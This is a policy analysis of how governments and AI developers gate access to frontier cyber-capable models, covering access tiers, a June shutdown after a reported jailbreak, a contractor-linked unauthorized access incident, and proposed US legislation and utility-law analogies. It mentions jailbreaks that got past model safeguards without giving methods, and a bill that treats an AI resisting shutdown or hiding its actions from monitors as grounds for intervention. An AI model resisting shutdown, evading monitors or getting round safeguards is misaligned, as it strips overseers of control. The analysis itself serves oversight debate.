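| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Proof of security work, such as an accreditation; staff background checks; stricter account security | Carry out authorised break-in tests and develop exploits |
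| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government; proof of authority to test such systems | Test critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Identity; intended use; a hardware security key for individuals | Review code, analyse malware, check repairs |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Identity, risk and intended use; separate approval for the newest cyber model | Carry out advanced authorised testing with specialised cyber models |

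Approval mainly reduces how often a model refuses security work, and the difference between tiers can be large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of requests for advanced techniques, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of the requests under its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only users with Red access could get, complied with 95.0%.

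Some of Anthropic's criteria are specific. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, advertises its testing services, employs two certified testers and supplies a recent report or client reference. Anthropic publishes these rules for the same class of models that the government's framework covers, which weakens the officials' case for keeping eligibility criteria secret, at least for the lower tiers. The published criteria for Specialized Access, where the government takes part in the review, are much less detailed.

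### What a refused or suspended user can do

An applicant whom OpenAI turns down may retry verification if the system offers another attempt. OpenAI tells applicants that its support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. On the company's forum, in the thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one applicant described four or five attempts that all ended with the same instruction to retry. Someone signing as "Smith", whose role is unclear, replied that the process did not support retries or appeals.

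Anthropic lets a refused applicant reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence. It promises to email the decision but not individual reasons, and it describes no appeal to anyone else. In an early October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, the company listed factors that may count against an organisation, including work outside defence, an identity that Anthropic cannot confirm, a location in a country where the authorities could compel access, and customers that are mainly military, intelligence or police bodies. An applicant can use this list to guess why it was refused, but may guess wrong and spend weeks collecting the wrong documents.

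Approved users have little security either. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's Romanian application form, *Solicită acces la Trusted Access for Cyber*, included contract terms in English as of August that gave the company wider power. Under those terms, OpenAI may take any action it considers necessary to protect its services "or its business", including ending access without a refund. A customer that breaks the terms must also cover OpenAI's resulting liabilities to third parties, and the usual cap on the customer's liability does not apply.

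After OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, it removed Daybreak Blue access from the affected accounts and apologised. The users had to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of getting their access back.

The developers can answer that they have to be able to cut off an attacker at once, and that a refused applicant can still use the ordinary models. Both points are fair. But the need for speed justifies suspending access before investigating, and neither company commits to investigating afterwards. The ordinary models are also little help to a professional tester if they refuse the tester's requests.

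### Expertise, speed, property and competition

The argument from expertise is that developers know what their models can do and see how people use them. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days so that it can find and study jailbreaks, and OpenAI looks for patterns of misuse across an account's conversations. An official who has only a single report of a jailbreak lacks this information.

After the June shutdown, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, but it might well score high on the last two because it took only a simple request. Developers and officials could therefore reasonably disagree about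 its severity, depending on which criteria they weighted most.

Expertise also does not make a developer impartial. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6-Cyber to be below "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In the same August announcement, it reported that the model had found over 400 flaws in an operating system's core that could give an attacker greater control of a machine. Both statements may be correct, but OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and launched the model before publishing the full evaluation report, so customers and critics could not check its judgment at launch.

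The evidence on speed favours the developers. Anthropic aims to decide Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks. It sets no target for Specialized Access and attributes the longer wait to the in-depth review with the government. However, Specialized Access applications are also the hardest cases, and heavy demand, not government involvement, has pushed Red Team reviews past their target.

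The property argument is that Anthropic and OpenAI paid to develop their models, and a business can normally choose its customers. The law limits that choice for some businesses, such as electricity companies, so the argument depends on whether access to a frontier model is a similar service.

Competition could discipline the developers without any regulator, because a customer refused by one company can go to another. This requires a rival model of similar quality, and one to Mythos Preview appeared in less than three months. OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that its June model was competitive with Mythos Preview on the exploit-building test ExploitBench and used about a third as many output tokens, the units of text that a model generates. Competition helps less when a customer has a problem that both companies care about, such as an identity that can't be verified or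 a location in an unsupported country. Axios found that the leading developers were converging on selective access, so a second application may meet much the same questions.

### Why state vetting might be worse

Loesel's main argument is that if a company needs official approval to release a model, the government can hold up the company's revenue and ask for something in return for approval. He expects these requests to change over time. Officials might first ask for proof that a model will not help build a cyberweapon, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy.

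A power over release also raises a free speech concern, because it can become a power over what a model is permitted to say. Loesel gives the example of China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the system to public AI services in 2023. Regulators then started withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology. The example shows how a registration scheme can turn into a licensing scheme, but it is weaker evidence about the United States, where courts can strike down official controls on speech and the government has no equivalent history of censorship.

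The June settlement partly supports Loesel, since Anthropic promised the government much more than a fix for the jailbreak, including an advance look at its reports on attackers. But the promises all concerned security, and some extended work already under way, so they do not amount to political control. Lutnick's remark about the model's "alignment" with US interests is closer to what Loesel fears. O'Brien reported that Trump was also raising the idea of government stakes in leading AI companies that month, though nothing public connects that idea to any decision about access.

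In May, Loesel proposed that developers voluntarily share their most capable models with CAISI a few weeks before release. The proposal faced a hard test in June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. CAISI's own department could still restrict the model three days after release, and did, because voluntary testing gives officials information without taking away their other powers.

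*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, has a similar worry about government pressure but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that companies negotiating with officials one at a time are vulnerable to pressure, especially one that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply chain risk. An industry-wide standard would give each company a stronger basis for refusing a demand. If that is right, the danger of coercion is a reason to limit what officials can ask for, and leaving every choice to individual companies may make the problem worse.

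The two companies' statements are more moderate than Loesel's. OpenAI objected to the approved list for GPT-5.6 Sol, saying that such a process keeps the best tools from businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It accepted the list because it thought this was the quickest route to a general release, and because it was still helping officials design a repeatable process. Altman told employees that the government-curated list was not sustainable in the long term, according to Quartz (2026).

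In its June 12 statement, Anthropic warned that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases if officials applied the same standard to everyone. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic was therefore objecting to the lack of a proper procedure, and it would give the state a stronger power than Loesel would.

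### Profit, and an advantage over rivals

Axios observed that selective access also lets the developers make money from dangerous capabilities ahead of a sale of shares, while keeping those capabilities away from criminals. Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing members $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once they had used up their free credits. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 and $30 for the same amounts. Anthropic's higher price may reflect the cost of running a bigger model, but scarcity may also help keep it high.

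The developers reply that they give a great deal away. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, in addition to its credits for Glasswing. OpenAI has committed $1 billion, with priority for poorly funded defenders such as water systems, local governments and community banks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. Credits probably cost a developer less than their face value, since they pay for its own product, and the developer still picks the recipients. Even so, if Anthropic had only wanted to profit from Mythos, it could have sold it to everyone in April.

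Being chosen for early access is valuable. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, had Mythos from the first day, while competitors outside the initial group had to wait. In June, Axios raised the possibility that selected firms would build products others could not match, but it did not report that this had happened.

Both companies limit this advantage by restricting approved users to internal work by default. A security firm that wants to use Mythos for its customers needs separate approval from Anthropic for each service. This stops a firm from reselling its access, but a bank that repairs its own software six months before its rivals still benefits. The best answer to the charge of favouritism is that access has widened. In April, about 50 organisations had Mythos. Since October, independent researchers with a paid account and a passport have been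 able to apply, and they can expect an answer in about two days.

### When private gating fails

Anthropic's control over Mythos failed on the day of the announcement, when an unauthorized group gained access to the model. The group included someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic investigated and found no evidence that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*.

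Neither developer claims its checks are perfect. OpenAI states in *Request Daybreak Access* that it expects its checks, combined with other safeguards, to reduce the risk of misuse but not to prevent all of it. Both companies have since tightened security for approved users. OpenAI requires individuals to use a physical security key, and Anthropic is phasing out the long-lived passwords that programs use to reach its models.

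These measures protect customers' accounts, but the April intruders got in through a contractor. A government list of approved customers would not have stopped them either. An outside inspector with the power to examine contractors might have found the weakness, or at least established independently how far the intruders got. The public currently has only Anthropic's statement that they went no further.

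## The case for published rules and an independent reviewer

Many critics of the June shutdown accept that the government may sometimes have to restrict a frontier model. They want Congress to grant that power in a statute, with public criteria, written findings, time limits and review by someone who did not make the original decision. Officials could still act fast and keep real secrets, but they could not restrict a model indefinitely on evidence that nobody else had examined.

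### Who is asking for what

The most modest request has the broadest support. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups wrote to Trump asking him to publish the voluntary framework. The signatories included Public Citizen and Common Cause on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some portions, but thought the public should see the standards, structure and operational details. They also wanted Congress to have the framework while writing its own rules for frontier AI. They did not ask for an outside reviewer or a right of appeal, which probably made it easier for groups with such different views of regulation to sign.

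The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes keeping Executive Order 14409 and adding to it. It mainly objects that the director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard for a covered model and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would act as outside assessors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the function an organisation performs. Security agencies would still make the final decision.

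In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI governance consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) sets out a test for whatever framework emerged: what makes a model covered, how long a review can last, who gets access, what a developer can do about a wrong decision, and what the public will learn. She argues that when the time for a review runs out, the developer should be free to release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and state their reasons. She would also give developers a written explanation and an appeal to a different authority, and give the public yearly statistics and prompt notice of any restriction. She considers the list of approved organisations possibly the most consequential part of the process, and the least examined.

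The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls on Congress to consider giving the president temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. These safeguards would apply whichever legal power an administration used. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it does not trust this administration with secret discretion. It points out that officials could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. Nothing suggests that they have done this, but under the present rules the public might never find out.

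### Rasser's agency

The most detailed design comes from Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US technology policy group. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, separates two problems. The government lacks a trusted body to evaluate models, and it lacks a law written for acting on what such a body finds. He would turn CAISI into an independent agency and have Congress write a narrow emergency power to go with it. The procedure has five steps:

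1. In the 30 days before release, the agency reviews the model, a third party validates the results, and the agency puts its findings in writing.
2. If someone reports a credible and acute threat, the agency has 72 hours to check that specific claim.
3. The agency then issues a temporary order with a remedy proportionate to the risk.
4. Independent evaluators validate the finding, and the agency produces a full written determination within 30 days.
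5. If the agency misses a deadline, the order lapses. The government bears the burden of proof throughout, and courts can review the result.

The remedies depend on the severity of the risk. A narrow jailbreak might call for only a patch and some monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to people misusing it, the agency could narrow access and require more logging. A dangerous capability behind weak safeguards would justify restrictions until the developer fixed the problem. An acute national security threat would lead to an emergency order, a classified review and the involvement of other agencies.

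The June 2 order disclaims compulsory review before release. In May, however, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a security review before release and compared it to the approval of new drugs, according to Rasser.

### June 2026 on Rasser's timetable

The table applies the procedure to the events of June, assuming that the emergency review began when Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic.

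| Date | What happened | What the procedure would have required |
|---|---|---|
| May 10 | Voluntary testing took place in the weeks before launch | Start of the 30-day review |
| June 9 | Anthropic released both models | Written findings complete |
| June 12 | Both models went offline | Start of the 72-hour check of the reported jailbreak |
| June 15 | Both models still offline | A judgment on the claim and a temporary remedy |
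| June 26 | Mythos 5 returned for listed organisations | Outside validation under way |
| June 30 | Lutnick withdrew the controls | Outside validation under way |
| July 15 | Fable 5 had been back for two weeks | Written determination due, or the order lapses |

The real shutdown lasted 18 days and ended about two weeks before the determination would have been due, so the 30-day limit would not have brought Fable 5 back any sooner. The earlier steps would have made more difference.

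Rasser's temporary order would come after the 72-hour check, so Fable 5 would probably have stayed online over the weekend. That is a drawback if the jailbreak was as serious as officials feared, and they would want the power to restrict a model during the check. By Monday evening, though, evaluators could have run Amazon's technique on weaker public models, as Anthropic later did. If the weaker models found the same flaws, the remedy would have been a patch and monitoring. The UK institute got past Fable 5's safeguards, which might have justified something stronger, such as temporarily narrower access, but neither finding supports a worldwide shutdown.

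The agency would also have needed a separate reason to restrict Mythos 5, and the public would have had the government's own findings on the jailbreak and the repair.

Rasser does not say whether the written determination is still due after officials lift an order early. If it is not, officials could restrict a model for 29 days, lift the order and never explain it. Congress could prevent this by requiring a determination after every emergency order, however short.

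### What the bills would do

Before the shutdown, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan had drafted the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The discussion draft is dated June 2, the day Trump signed his order. De Mooy describes its main tools as transparency requirements, independent audits and security testing. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would also override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but only for three years.

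On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, two from each party, introduced a bill that grew out of the draft (Office of Rep. Obernolte: *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

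The secretary could issue a provisional order as soon as he made a preliminary determination. Before doing so, he would have to either give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem or explain in writing why there was no time. The order would have to state its basis, the criteria for lifting it and any correction that would remove the risk. It would expire within 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and each renewal would require new findings. The secretary could not issue a second provisional order over the same conduct unless the facts were materially different, whereas Lutnick kept more freedom to reimpose his controls.

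If the bill had been law in June, congressional committees would have received the order by June 15, and Anthropic would have had until June 22 to request a hearing. Lutnick would also have had to publish his reasons for lifting the restrictions on June 26 and June 30, except for any sensitive passages. He would not have had to publish the provisional order.

Anthropic's main defence in June, that weaker models could do the same thing, might not have succeeded under this bill. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get elsewhere, but not if the other source is also a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic would have had to rely on another clause, which counts a model's help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not publicly available".

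The bill has a larger gap. Section 8 would be the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's letter cited a different ground, possible diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could do the same and argue that export law still applied. The Center for American Progress avoids this problem by asking for the same safeguards whatever authority officials use.

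The reviewer in this bill is also less independent than Rasser's. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed private organisation to assess how they manage risk, which would have to refer an imminent danger to the secretary within 72 hours. But the secretary would decide on emergency orders, appoint the official who licenses these organisations, and hold the hearing or choose who holds it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that it drops the earlier draft's whistleblower protections, although it creates a confidential channel for reporting safety incidents. Those protections matter because an employee may be outsiders' only source of information about a decision made in private.

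The same day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced another bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require companies to be able to shut down their most expensive AI systems. The homeland security secretary could order them to do so after certain incidents, including a system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths by conduct that its developer did not intend. The bill would not have authorised the June order, because a jailbreak that researchers find in structured testing would not qualify. It would not have prevented the order either, because it would not change export law. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, supports the bill, so his group evidently wants the government to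 be able to stop a model as well as to explain its rules.

| | June 12 letter | Rasser's agency | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets notice | Anthropic, under 90 minutes before it had to comply | Not specified | The developer, in advance unless the risk is too imminent | The developer, which must tell users where practicable |
| Who may appeal | The letter set out no procedure | Courts can review; he does not say who could sue | The developer: a hearing, then a court once the order is final | The developer: a petition within 48 hours, or a court within 60 days |
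| What Congress gets | Nothing required by the letter | Reviews by the Government Accountability Office | Each order within 3 days; a report twice a year | A report on each order |
| What the public gets | Nothing required by the letter | Unclassified findings | Final orders, renewals and reasons for lifting an order | No publication requirement |
| Time limit | None | 30 days without a written determination | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | None |

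Customers get very little from any of these. Lieu's bill would at least require a company to tell its users about an order and how it might affect them. Neither of the July bills sets criteria for trusted partners or gives a rejected applicant any recourse. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer delay its public report on a model while, for security reasons, it offers the model only under confidentiality terms. The developer would still have to give the Commerce Department a copy. Early access for selected partners could therefore remain as private as it is now.

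None of this is law. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Later that month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Both July bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats are set to control both chambers in the next Congress. A bill that limits the president's discretion would still need his signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

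### The European Union's published powers

European officials already have written powers to examine frontier models. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission, which works through its AI Office, can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, set a deadline and mention the fines for misleading answers. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code, but it must again state its reasons and set a deadline.

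Anyone can therefore read what European officials may demand and on what grounds, which is roughly what the September coalition wants from the White House. But Articles 91 and 92 cover only information and testing, while Article 93 covers the power to make a developer restrict or withdraw a model. The Act also leaves national security to the member states, so their intelligence agencies may be no more open than the American ones. A company that builds on another firm's model can complain under Article 89 that the developer has broken the Act, but it has no right to take part in an evaluation.

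### Capture, delay and money

Critics of Rasser's plan say the industry would capture the agency, especially if private evaluators did much of its work. Rasser answers that the June shutdown was already a case of capture, because one company's private report to a cabinet secretary set it off. He considers the risk under a statute "strictly less". That is too confident, because Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation, and an agency would give companies a permanent target for lobbying.

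Rasser's safeguards are more persuasive than the comparison. He proposes fixed and staggered terms for the agency's leaders, limits on moving between the agency and industry, several competing evaluators, public funding, and a date on which the agency expires unless Congress renews it. If developers chose their evaluators, however, the evaluators could still attract business by being lenient. The Federation of American Scientists would avoid this by using research centres that do not depend on developers' money. But those centres depend on the government, and the ones the Federation names work under Pentagon contracts. Anthropic might not regard them as neutral while it was suing the Pentagon.

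Thirty days is a long wait when a rival can match a model within three months. Rasser expects the review to run alongside the testing that developers already do, so it would add little delay. A company can also plan around a scheduled review, whereas the losses from a sudden shutdown have no clear upper limit. This argument is convincing if officials keep to the deadline. They could quietly extend it by asking for more information, so De Mooy's default to release is a useful addition.

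The 72-hour check looks feasible for a specific claim because CAISI has already completed more than 40 evaluations and has testing agreements with five developers. Some claims would take longer. A suspicion about a customer's foreign ties, as with SK Telecom, would need investigators because testing the model would not resolve it.

Money is a harder problem. Rasser says CAISI has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. He cites an estimate of $84 million a year for a properly equipped centre and proposals for $100 million. Both sums are smaller than the increase Kessler's export control bureau was seeking in July. Rasser would also let the agency pay above normal government rates and borrow staff from the National Security Agency and the national laboratories.

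If an agency's orders lapse when it misses a deadline, underfunding would be especially dangerous, because a necessary restriction could end for lack of staff. Congress would have to fund the agency before imposing the deadlines. Funding would not make CAISI independent, because the commerce secretary can dismiss its leaders at will. De Mooy writes that, days after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Rasser agrees that the centre is politically exposed and sees this as the reason for a statute.

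### Smaller developers

Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies warned in their September letter that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. Publishing the rules would remove that advantage, but complying with them might create another, since a company with a large legal and testing staff can handle a review more easily than a start-up can.

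The FRONTIER Act adds duties as companies grow. The basic duties apply to anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Annual audits start at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and the continuing outside assessment starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Emergency orders could apply to any frontier developer. Rasser's review before release has no tiers, and he does not say how a small company would cope with it.

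De Mooy calls a threshold based on computing power a screen rather than a definition of risk, because developers can stay below the threshold and more efficient methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing. The bill closes one of the gaps she describes by counting later training as well as the original run. She would combine a published threshold with tests of what the model can do.

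For developers who publish their weights, a review before release may be the only kind that has much effect, since an emergency order would come too late. It would also be the most burdensome kind, since many of these developers have little revenue from the model to pay for it.

### Prior restraint

American courts presume that a government order blocking speech before publication, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. They have not settled how far releasing a model, or giving someone access to one, counts as speech. If it does, Rasser's compulsory review may be more vulnerable than the June letter was, because the review would delay every frontier model, including harmless ones.

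Supporters can reply that courts have tolerated some prior review under strict procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court required film censors to bear the burden of proof, keep any restraint before a court ruling brief, and ensure a prompt judicial decision. Rasser's emergency orders follow much of this pattern, but his 30-day review does not, because a developer would have to wait even if nobody had alleged any danger. Making that review voluntary, or limiting it to models above a published capability threshold, would reduce the problem.

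The FRONTIER Act requires no approval before release, which makes it less vulnerable to legal challenge. But it would stop courts from reviewing a provisional order until the secretary had made it final, which could take up to 45 days. The exception is for claims that section 8, or the secretary's authority under the bill, is unconstitutional. A developer who accepted the law but believed that a particular order violated its freedom of speech might have to wait, and an order as short as the one in June could end before any judge considered that claim.

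## The case for users as people owed a service, and what utility regulation shows

Most proposals for a statute or an independent reviewer concern the relationship between the government and the developer. Some scholars and former regulators start instead with the people who depend on the model. They argue that when a business controls something scarce and important, people who have organised their work around it have a claim to fair terms, which can include a warning before the supply stops and a hearing when it is rationed. American law has recognised such claims for well over a century, in businesses from grain storage to telephones.

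In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) call the leading models essential infrastructure and would bar developers from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service. Wheeler used to chair the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecom companies. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together take nearly 90% of the revenue from selling model access to other software companies. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, goes further, with proposals that include price regulation and a public alternative to the private models.

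These writers worry mainly about developers that compete with their own customers. But a duty of fair treatment would matter just as much when security officials help draw up the list of users.

### Four groups with different interests

Paying customers want continuous access. After the June shutdown, De Mooy wrote that universities, health systems and banks that build on frontier models now depend on access that is uncertain. A developer can also cut off a customer by choice. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a startup whose coding tool used Claude, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that might soon belong to a rival.

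Defenders who are left off an access list want to be added. In April, ICBA (2026), the trade association for American community banks, described Project Glasswing as an initiative of large corporations. It was lobbying Glasswing's members, the Treasury and the White House to consider small banks too. In June, Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained that the Treasury had done no more than meet the chief executives of big banks and ask Anthropic for access to Mythos.

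A small bank may need its vendors to have access more than it needs access itself. *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reports that community banks rely on outside vendors to keep up with AI. Warren's letter attributes 30% of data breaches in 2025 to third-party vendors. If a vendor can use Mythos to repair software that hundreds of banks run, those banks benefit without using the model themselves. The June 2 order supports this approach by creating a clearing house to coordinate finding flaws and distributing repairs. It also directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help small institutions get covered models "where appropriate", but CISA lost almost a third of its workforce in 2025, according to Warren.

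Rivals of favoured firms want equal terms, and timing may matter more to them than access itself. Open-source developers also faced uncertainty about the rules. In August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that lower-cost open models would be exempt. Eight days later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a report that officials were preparing to include powerful open-weight models after all. Without the text of the plan, a small developer could not tell which version to prepare for. Stan thought that briefing these developers would resolve most of the competition complaint, but a briefing would not help a security firm whose competitor gets a model first.

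The largest group never uses the model but bears its risks. Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) describes a 2024 ransomware attack on Ascension, a network of 140 hospitals in 19 states, that forced several hospitals to send ambulances elsewhere. A patient has reason to want the hospital to have the best defensive tools and the developer to refuse careless or hostile customers. If only customers had a right to be heard, nobody in the proceeding would have a direct interest in refusing such customers.

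### The duty to serve

Under the common law, innkeepers and carriers had to accept anyone who could pay, at a reasonable price, unless they had a good reason to refuse, such as a full inn or a guest who threatened the others. A traveller arriving at night had little choice of inn, and the innkeeper had offered to serve the public.

The US Supreme Court extended this reasoning in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Illinois had capped the prices that Chicago's grain warehouses could charge, and the owners argued that the cap took their property without due process. The Court upheld the cap. Chief Justice Morrison Waite reasoned that owners who devote their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept some public control over that use. Nine firms controlled the warehouses and agreed on their prices each year, so the case did not depend on a single monopolist. Justice Stephen Field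 objected in dissent that the same reasoning would put every business at the mercy of the legislature. His objection is still a good one, because many private products are important to the public, so importance alone can't be the test.

Telecom companies acquired similar duties early on. *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026), given to a Senate subcommittee, traces them to the 1846 bylaws of Samuel Morse's telegraph company. The company had to send messages in the order they arrived, "without regard to sex, wealth, or station". The bylaws let government messages go first in great public emergencies, so other customers could know in advance when the state would have priority.

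The Communications Act of 1934 has more detailed duties for common carriers, which are companies that offer to carry messages for the public:

- Section 201 requires them to provide service on reasonable request, on just and reasonable terms.
- Section 202 forbids unjust or unreasonable discrimination between customers, including undue preferences.
- Section 208 lets anyone complain to the FCC about a violation.
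- Section 214 forbids them to discontinue service to a community without the FCC's approval, though the FCC can authorise an emergency stop.

None of this currently protects a Claude or ChatGPT customer. A federal appeals court held in January 2025 that even broadband companies fall outside the common-carrier rules, so a similar duty for AI developers would almost certainly need a new law. Section 214 also protects communities rather than individual subscribers, so the closest comparison is a shutdown for all users, such as the one on June 12, not the suspension of one account.

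Rights like these are of little use to a household that can't afford a lawyer. Most states therefore have a consumer advocate, a public office with lawyers and economists who represent customers before the state utility commission. One customer has no reason to pay an expert to check a utility's accounts, but an office acting for millions does. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2014) found that regulators in states with consumer advocates allowed electric utilities lower returns on their investments. An AI users' advocate could represent small banks and rural hospitals in the same way. Patients and bank customers might need a different advocate, because their interest in restricting risky users could conflict with other users' interest in access.

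### Opening the proceeding

Until the 1960s, regulators often let only parties with money at stake take part in proceedings. Two court decisions changed this. In *Scenic Hudson Preservation Conference v. Federal Power Commission* (1965), conservationists challenged a licence for a hydroelectric plant at Storm King Mountain in New York. The commission argued that they had suffered no economic injury. The court held that their demonstrated interest in the area's scenery and recreation was enough to bring the case, and it sent the licence back because the commission had not properly examined the alternatives. It also told the commission to protect the public actively instead of acting as an umpire between the parties that appeared before it.

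The following year, in *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC*, a church group and Black residents opposed the renewal of a television station's licence in Jackson, Mississippi, accusing the station of racial discrimination in its programming. The FCC had refused to let them take part because the station had neither injured them economically nor interfered with a broadcast signal of theirs. Judge Warren Burger ruled that the FCC had to let responsible representatives of the audience take part. He also let the FCC limit their number, which addresses the concern that millions of users would overwhelm a proceeding.

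In both cases, the excluded citizens knew about a formal proceeding and wanted to join it. The 2026 access decisions involved no such proceeding. A right to intervene would therefore be useless unless Congress or the administration first created a procedure with a file, a decision-maker and a date.

| Group | Closest protection in utility law | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers who lose access | Approval before a carrier abandons a community, with an emergency exception | No warning before the June shutdown |
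| Defenders left off a list | Published priority classes, exceptions and appeals | No public criteria for trusted partners |
| Rivals of favoured firms | Ban on unreasonable discrimination, with a right to complain | Protection only through the developers' own terms |
| People who bear the risks | Consumer advocates and intervention by citizens' groups | No designated representative |

### Public queues for gas and telephone lines

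In the early 1970s, many interstate pipelines could not get enough natural gas to meet their contracts. The Federal Power Commission responded in 1973 with Order No. 467-B, a published priority list with nine classes. Homes and small businesses that used less than 50,000 cubic feet on a peak day came first. Larger commercial customers came next, along with factories that needed gas as a raw material, for a particular process, or to protect their plant. The lowest class was the largest industrial users with interruptible contracts, who could burn another fuel. A pipeline had to cut off a lower class completely before it reduced deliveries to a higher one.

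A customer could petition for an exception in extraordinary circumstances. Pipelines could also make emergency deliveries to prevent irreparable injury to life or property. In 1974 a federal appeals court treated the order as a statement of policy, so the commission still had to justify the priorities when it applied them to a particular pipeline.

Publishing the ranking also exposed it to criticism. Under the 1973 order, a large hospital counted as a large commercial customer and ranked below a corner shop. Congress later set its own priorities in the Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978, which named schools and hospitals in the top group. An AI priority list would probably contain similar mistakes, and the people it ranked wrongly would be the first to notice them.

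The gas shortage is also a warning, because the government was carefully rationing a shortage it had helped create. Federal price ceilings had discouraged producers from supplying the interstate market. An orderly queue for frontier models could make an unnecessary restriction easier to tolerate, so officials would have to justify the restriction itself as well as the order of the queue.

The Telecommunications Service Priority programme is closer to the 2026 problem because it covers national security users. The FCC adopted its rules in 1988, and CISA now runs it. When a disaster damages the network, telecom companies must install or repair priority lines before others. The public rules sort essential users into four groups:

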